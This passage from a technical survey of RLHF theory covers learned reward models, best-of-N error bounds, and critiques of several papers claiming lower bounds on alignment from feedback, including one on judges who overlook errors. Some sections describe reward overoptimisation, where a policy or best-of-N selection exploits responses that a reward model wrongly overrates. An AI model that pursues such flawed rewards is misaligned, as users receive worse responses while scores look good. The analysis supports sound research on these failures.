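| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with its gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked responses perfectly, but training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true one. With longer training, however, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

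Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to train the policy.

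The first three rows of the table are also relevant to choosing which comparisons to collect. A reward model trained on pairs of the policy's own responses was better at both separating and ranking the policy's responses.

### When the reward comes from comparisons

Training works the same way with a learned reward as with the true one, so the same step counts apply if the learned reward meets the same assumptions. They are then the number of steps needed to reach a high learned reward, but the true reward may be lower.

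Response coverage may be very low when the reward comes from a reward model. A right-or-wrong reward makes every acceptable response optimal, but a reward model gives scores with many decimal places, so perhaps only one response gets the highest score, and the base model may almost never produce it. Measuring the trained policy against a less demanding target avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues extend their main theorem to any target policy, with a condition that depends on how well the base model covers that policy's responses.

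For best-of-N, the guarantee that more samples can only help disappears. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound its shortfall in true reward by roughly

$$\frac{\mathcal C}{N}+\sqrt N\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{RM}},$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\epsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. The second term grows because the base model produces a response of probability $1/N$ so rarely that the reward model can overrate it by $\sqrt N\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$ without exceeding that average error. With $N$ samples, such a response will probably turn up and win.

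For $\mathcal C=6$ and an error of 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 110 samples, where it is 0.16. With 10,000 samples it reaches 1, the whole reward range. A matching lower bound shows that the loss grows this way on some problems. The same paper gives a pessimistic alternative that limits how far a high score can raise a response's chance of selection. Its bound is about $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$, or 0.024 here, and doesn't grow with more samples.

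The squared error of a linear reward falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the best achievable bound takes eight times as many comparisons with best-of-N but four times as many with the pessimistic method.

Some errors in a learned reward speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy gradient can shift probability toward responses of middling reward and stall there for an arbitrarily long time, so a reward model that underrates those responses can help. In the one-prompt problem above, a reward model that wrongly gave response 2 a score of 0 would prevent this stall. The paper also tests accuracy measures that weight ranking errors by the harm they do to training. These measures usually predicted a model's performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still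 weak.

The theory assumes a true reward, so it leaves out a risk of resetting the reference. Each reset lets the policy move further from the responses that people compared. After enough resets, the policy produces whatever responses have the highest learned reward, even where that reward is wrong. DeepSeekMath, a paper on a mathematics model, resets the reference when it also retrains the reward model.

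## Lower bounds for very large task spaces and imperfect feedback

A shared reward class can make the number of comparisons needed independent of the number of possible responses, but only if the labels are informative and the class fits the true reward. Several recent papers argue that alignment by feedback still becomes infeasible because there are too many tasks, too many kinds of people or too many errors in the labels. Assessing each argument requires knowing which quantity grows and whether a theorem proves that it must grow.

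### Agreement on every task

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication people and AI systems need before they agree. There are $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states of the world, and a function $f_j$ gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Agents start with their own prior beliefs and some private information, then exchange messages that rule out states. A human A and an AI system R agree on task $j$ if, with probability above $1-\delta$,

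$$\big|\,\mathbb E_A[f_j\mid\text{what A knows}]-\mathbb E_R[f_j\mid\text{what R knows}]\,\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

The standard requires this for every task and every pair of agents.

Nayebi proves that for some tasks, every protocol needs on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. In the tasks used for the proof, each agent holds a private random number and $f_j$ is proportional to the sum of these numbers. No agent can estimate the sum to within ε without learning the other agents' numbers about that precisely. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the proof gives a minimum of 5.6 bits per task for one human and one AI system, or 5.6 million bits for a million tasks.

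The factor $M$ arises because the numbers for different tasks are independent, as in the tabular setting. If every $f_j$ is instead a weighted sum of the same 100 known features, someone who could state the weights would need about 14 bits for each, or 1,400 bits in total, for any number of tasks. Learning the weights from comparisons takes more feedback, but the amount still isn't multiplied by $M$.

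The proof doesn't justify the factor $N^2$, because it counts the communication between each pair of agents separately, although one message can serve many pairs. In Nayebi's example, the agents could pass a running total down a line and send the final total back. For 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, that takes about 2,000 messages of 26 bits, or 52,000 bits per task, while the pair-by-pair count comes to 2.8 million bits. The example therefore supports growth roughly in proportion to $N$. The correction makes no difference for one human and one AI system.

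The paper's warnings about huge task spaces rest on the number of states $D$, which appears in the upper bound for agents with unlimited computing power, $MN^2D+M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages, but not in the lower bound. The first term comes from reconciling different priors. An earlier theorem by Scott Aaronson, which Nayebi cites, shows that two agents who share a prior from the start need only on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are.

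For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's bound is exponential. Each agent estimates what the others expect by sampling possible conversations. With $B$ branches at every message, the computation grows roughly as $B$ raised to the number of messages. For two agents, one task, ten states and ε = 0.1, $B$ is at least 400 and the first term of the bound is about $400^{40}$, or $10^{104}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

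This is again an upper bound on the running time of one protocol, and no theorem in the paper shows that every protocol takes exponential time. Nayebi illustrates the bound with two agents who share a prior, a single task with one possible state, and tolerances of one half, and gets a value with 26 billion digits. But with only one state, $f_j$ has only one value, which both agents can evaluate, so they agree before anyone sends a message. Nayebi also lists conditions that would make agreement easier, such as beliefs that are easy to sample from and priors that start close together because models learn from human text.

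RLHF doesn't have to meet this standard. Its suboptimality is an average over prompts, so if 1,000 kinds of task make up 95% of use and rewards lie between 0 and 1, failing on all the other tasks adds at most 0.05 to it. But if a million unrelated tasks are equally common, doing well on 95% of them still requires information about most of them. A policy also needs only to pick a good response, even if the model and the user would disagree about how good it is. Agreement isn't enough either, since two agents can agree on a value and both be wrong.

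### Feedback that is wrong on some prompts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on a share $\alpha$ of prompts, the hard ones. A learner who adopts the best policy for the wrong world loses $G$ in average reward. On a hard prompt, the chance of each verdict differs from 50% by a bias $b$, in a direction that depends on the world. On the other prompts, the labels are coin flips.

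The lower bound takes three steps:

1. One label on a hard prompt separates the worlds by a KL divergence of $\kappa=4b\,\mathrm{artanh}(2b)$, which is about $8b^2$ for small $b$. Other labels contribute nothing.
2. Among $n$ prompts, about $\alpha n$ are hard, so the total divergence is at most $n\alpha\kappa$.
3. By a standard inequality, any test confuses two worlds with probability at least a quarter of $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, and each confusion costs $G$.

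In the worse of the two worlds, every learner's expected loss is therefore at least

$$\frac G4\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}.$$

This gap closes exponentially fast, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. If 5% of prompts are hard, $b=0.1$ and the wrong policy loses 1 on each hard prompt, then $G=0.05$. The guaranteed loss starts at 0.0125 and halves every 171 prompts.

Gaikwad then supposes that a calibration oracle flags the hard prompts, so the learner collects labels only on those and follows the majority. Getting the loss down to 1% of $G$ takes at most 230 labels, which means going through about 4,600 prompts to find enough hard ones. The lower bound for the same accuracy is about 800 prompts, and both prompt counts scale as $1/(\alpha b^2)$. That bound already applies to a learner who knows which prompts are hard, because both worlds have the same hard prompts, so the oracle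 does not overcome the barrier as Gaikwad says it does. In this model, the oracle reduces the number of prompts people label from 4,600 to 230.

The set-up has a more serious problem. Gaikwad defines the bias relative to the truly better response, which wins 60% of votes in one world and 40% in the other. The better response also switches between the worlds, so with two responses, the same one gets 60% of the votes in both. For example, labellers might prefer the confident answer to medical questions 60% of the time, both in a world where it is better and in one where they are being misled. The data are identical, so the KL divergence is zero and no number of labels can tell the worlds apart. The proof instead assumes that the votes switch along with the better response, which makes them weak but valid evidence of which response is better.

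Under the literal definition, the barrier is worse than in the theorem, because any learner loses at least $G/2$ in one of the worlds if the stakes are the same in both. The majority vote among flagged prompts no longer works either. Knowing where feedback is unreliable still helps, because it shows where better feedback is needed. If an expert is right 90% of the time and the bias has the same direction on all hard prompts, the majority of three expert verdicts identifies the wrong world about 3% of the time. If the direction varies from prompt to prompt, experts have to judge each kind of prompt separately.

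With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss $G$ also can't exceed $\alpha$, the fraction of prompts that are hard. This is reassuring about average quality, but less so if mistakes on the hard prompts are dangerous.

### Representing everyone robustly

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue for an "Alignment Trilemma". They say no RLHF system can represent a diverse population and withstand attacks and changing conditions at an affordable cost. They define the terms as follows:

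- A policy is ε-representative if the learned estimate of its value is within ε of the population's average value for it.
- It is δ-robust if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a random perturbation, the population's average value stays above some minimum.
- Training is tractable if the data and computing it needs grow only polynomially.

In their main formula, achieving the first two takes on the order of $\kappa\,2^{d}/(\varepsilon^2n\delta)$ operations, where $d$ is the number of context dimensions, $n$ is the size of the population and $\kappa$ is a further factor. The factor $2^{d}$ corresponds to a tabular setting, which treats every combination of $d$ yes-or-no features of the context as a separate case.

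Sahoo and colleagues write "we prove" in the abstract, but they state the trilemma only informally, don't derive the formula, and refer to their "complexity sketches" under limitations. The formula also has the population size in the denominator, which implies that representing a thousand times as many people would take a thousandth of the operations. For $d=50$, a million people, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1, it gives about $10^{16}$ operations, or roughly ten seconds on one modern AI chip. At $d=100$ it gives $10^{31}$, so the result depends mainly on the exponential in $d$, which they don't prove.

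Two of the definitions are easier to satisfy than the argument suggests. Estimating a population average to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 randomly chosen people, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sampling can also test robustness as defined. If a policy holds up under 3,000 random perturbations, its failure rate is very probably below 0.1%. Each of those tests needs its own ratings, so the total is large, but it doesn't grow with the number of people or possible perturbations. Elsewhere in the paper, robustness means surviving the worst possible perturbation, which can be far harder to check. Checking a policy is also easier than finding one. A stronger trilemma could therefore be true, but it is still a conjecture.

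The definition of representativeness also misses the concern that motivates the paper. If 90% of people value a policy at 1 and 10% value it at 0, an estimate of 0.9 is perfectly representative, even though the minority gets nothing. Sahoo and colleagues cite a theorem from *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a single reward function can't capture the preferences of diverse groups. One could instead learn a reward function for each group. With 20 known groups and 100 features, this would raise the linear estimate from 40,000 comparisons to at most 800,000, in proportion to the number of groups. But more data can't settle whose preferences should win when groups disagree. Sahoo and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirements, for example by representing a core set of values or defending only against plausible attacks.

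### Preferences that no single reward explains

People may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can represent those preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, ranking 500 responses takes on the order of 4,500 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. But if preferences are arbitrary, the result for one pair doesn't help predict any other, so learning them all requires comparing each of the 124,750 pairs.

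In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (May 2026), Guo claims that any misfit between the Bradley–Terry model and people's true preferences changes how the number of comparisons needed scales. Let $m$ be the number of responses, $\Delta$ the smallest reward gap, and $\gamma$ the largest difference between a true win probability and the one that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts. According to the thesis, if pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons jumps from order $m\log m/\Delta^2$ at $\gamma=0$ to at least order $m^2/\gamma^2$ for every $\gamma>0$.

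Guo's formula can't be right for very small misfits. A misfit of γ changes the probability of each verdict by at most γ, so it changes a method's probability of success with $n$ comparisons by at most $n\gamma$. If a method ranks the responses correctly from a million comparisons when the model holds, a misfit of one in a billion raises its chance of failure by at most 0.1 percentage points. Under Guo's formula, ranking 500 responses with that misfit would take about $10^{23}$ comparisons. The formula also implies that a larger misfit makes the task easier.

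An information argument in the proof shows that at least $\log m/(4\gamma^2)$ comparisons are necessary, but the next expression replaces this with $m^2/\gamma^2$, and no step connects the two. For 500 responses, the second number is 160,000 times the first. In a later step, the old rate continues until $\gamma$ exceeds $\Delta/m$, which contradicts the claim about any misfit.

In Guo's simulations with 500 responses, a misfit raised the number of comparisons needed from 19,412 to 387,241. With 100 responses, the number rose from 1,847 to 15,329 at γ = 0.01, where the formula gives 100 million before constants. Guo acknowledges that such measurements can't confirm a jump at zero. Guo also infers misfits of 0.06 to 0.14 in real data from disagreement between labellers, but labellers would often disagree even under a Bradley–Terry model with no misfit.

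Older work on ranking points the other way. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, rank responses simply by counting how many comparisons each one wins. The target is a response's average win rate against the whole pool, which exists whether or not any reward function does. If neighbouring win rates differ by at least $\Delta_\tau$, counting recovers the ranking with on the order of

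$$\frac{m\log m}{\Delta_\tau^2}$$

comparisons of random pairs, with no condition on the pairwise probabilities. No method can do better by more than a constant factor, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Misfit therefore causes no jump. A misfit of γ moves each average win rate by at most γ, so it can't change the order of two responses whose rates differ by more than $2\gamma$.

If the best of 500 responses leads by 0.1 in average win rate, estimating every win rate to within 0.05 is enough to find it. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 2,000 comparisons per response, or about 500,000 in total, since each comparison counts for two responses. Deciding which response is better in each of the 124,750 pairs, at 600 votes per pair, would take about 75 million comparisons.

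Shah and Wainwright's lower bound implies that ranking 500 responses exactly takes millions of comparisons, because their average win rates lie between 0 and 1 and so can't all be more than about 0.002 apart. So many comparisons are needed because the pairs are chosen at random, and this is true even if the model is correct. The figure of 4,500 assumes that the learner chooses each pair based on earlier verdicts and that even neighbouring responses are easy to tell apart.

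Choosing which pairs to compare also helps when there is no reward function. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) assumes only that a better item beats any third item at least as often as a worse one does, and that the margins satisfy a triangle inequality. The number of comparisons needed to find the best item then grows in proportion to the number of items $m$, and a full ranking needs at most a factor of order $(\log\log m)^3$ more comparisons than the lower bound. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) even allows cyclic preferences. Its adaptive method finds an order that contradicts nearly as few preferences as possible, using a nearly optimal number of labels.

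However, each of these results changes the goal. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three have the same average win rate and no ranking is correct. Giving each response a third of the time is a sensible policy, because no response beats that mixture more than half the time. Regret bounds for general preferences use this kind of target. Average win rates also depend on the pool of responses, so adding near-copies of one response can change the order of the others.

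### Judges who overlook the difference

A 50–50 split usually suggests that two responses are equally good. It can also mean that one of them contains a serious error that labellers didn't notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a paper from July 2026, models both possibilities. Let $g$ be the reward gap that a judge would find after careful thought. The observed log-odds of preferring the first response are

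$$\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)}=h+a\,g,$$

where $a\ge0$ measures attention and $h$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for confident or familiar-looking answers. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with $a=1$ and $h=0$.

Even if the learner knows $a$ and there is no default, low attention is expensive. Telling a gap of $g$ from a gap of $-g$ with error probability at most δ requires

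$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\delta)^2}{a^2g^2}$$

labels. For $g=1$ and δ = 5%, that is at least 324 labels when $a=0.1$ and 32,400 when $a=0.01$. When $a=0$, the labels contain no information about the gap.

Usually the learner doesn't know $a$ or $h$, and then more labels may not help at all. These three situations produce the same votes:

| True reward gap | Attention | Default | Votes for the first response |
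|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 55% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 55% |

In the last row, the first response is much worse and still wins. A million labels would measure the 55% win rate very precisely but wouldn't show which row is true. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general: for any candidate rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly. The result allows a different default for every pair, which is extreme. If $h$ depended only on a few known features, such as length, the data would narrow the possible explanations much more.

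When attention varies between pairs, a learner can also rank responses wrongly even if the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A is best, B second and C third. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, because its advantages are subtle, while B beats C 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put B above A. Counting wins makes the same mistake, since B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%. Choosing the response that wins a majority against each rival would give A, so the error in this example comes from how the learner combines the votes. Choosing by majority fails when a default or an unnoticed error reverses the majority.

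Xing also gives a bound for choosing among many reward functions. If label $t$ separates any two of $|\mathcal R|$ equally likely candidates by a KL divergence of at most $d_t$, the probability of picking the wrong one is at least

$$1-\frac{\sum_t d_t+\log2}{\log|\mathcal R|}.$$

When attention is low, $d_t$ is proportional to the square of attention. Gaps of ±1 at an attention of 0.1 give $d_t=0.005$, so with a million candidates, a 5% error probability requires at least 2,500 labels. At an attention of 0.01, it requires at least 250,000. The bound therefore depends on the total information that judges notice rather than the number of labels. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) also treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity, and concludes that more data alone can't overcome its lower bound while that capacity stays fixed. In Xing's bound, by contrast, every extra label can add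 information as long as attention is above zero.

Votes from Chatbot Arena depart from a single reward by a small but real amount. Xing analysed 15,001 of these votes on 74 pairs of chatbots and found that circular preferences accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average ($p=0.008$). After a correction for noise, the best single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts can also create circular preferences, so the misfit needn't come from inattention. But a small misfit doesn't show that judges are attentive, since a default that favours the same chatbots everywhere fits a single reward perfectly.

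The strongest reply is that developers can increase judges' attention by giving them more time, using experts, or having another model point out possible errors. The required number of labels falls with the square of attention, so a method that doubles attention is worth paying for if each label then costs less than four times as much. Xing also suggests recording response times, which could help distinguish a quick guess from a close decision. Developers can check attention more directly by planting known errors and counting how often judges catch them. This measures attention only to errors of that kind, so it may miss errors that neither the judges nor the developer would recognise.
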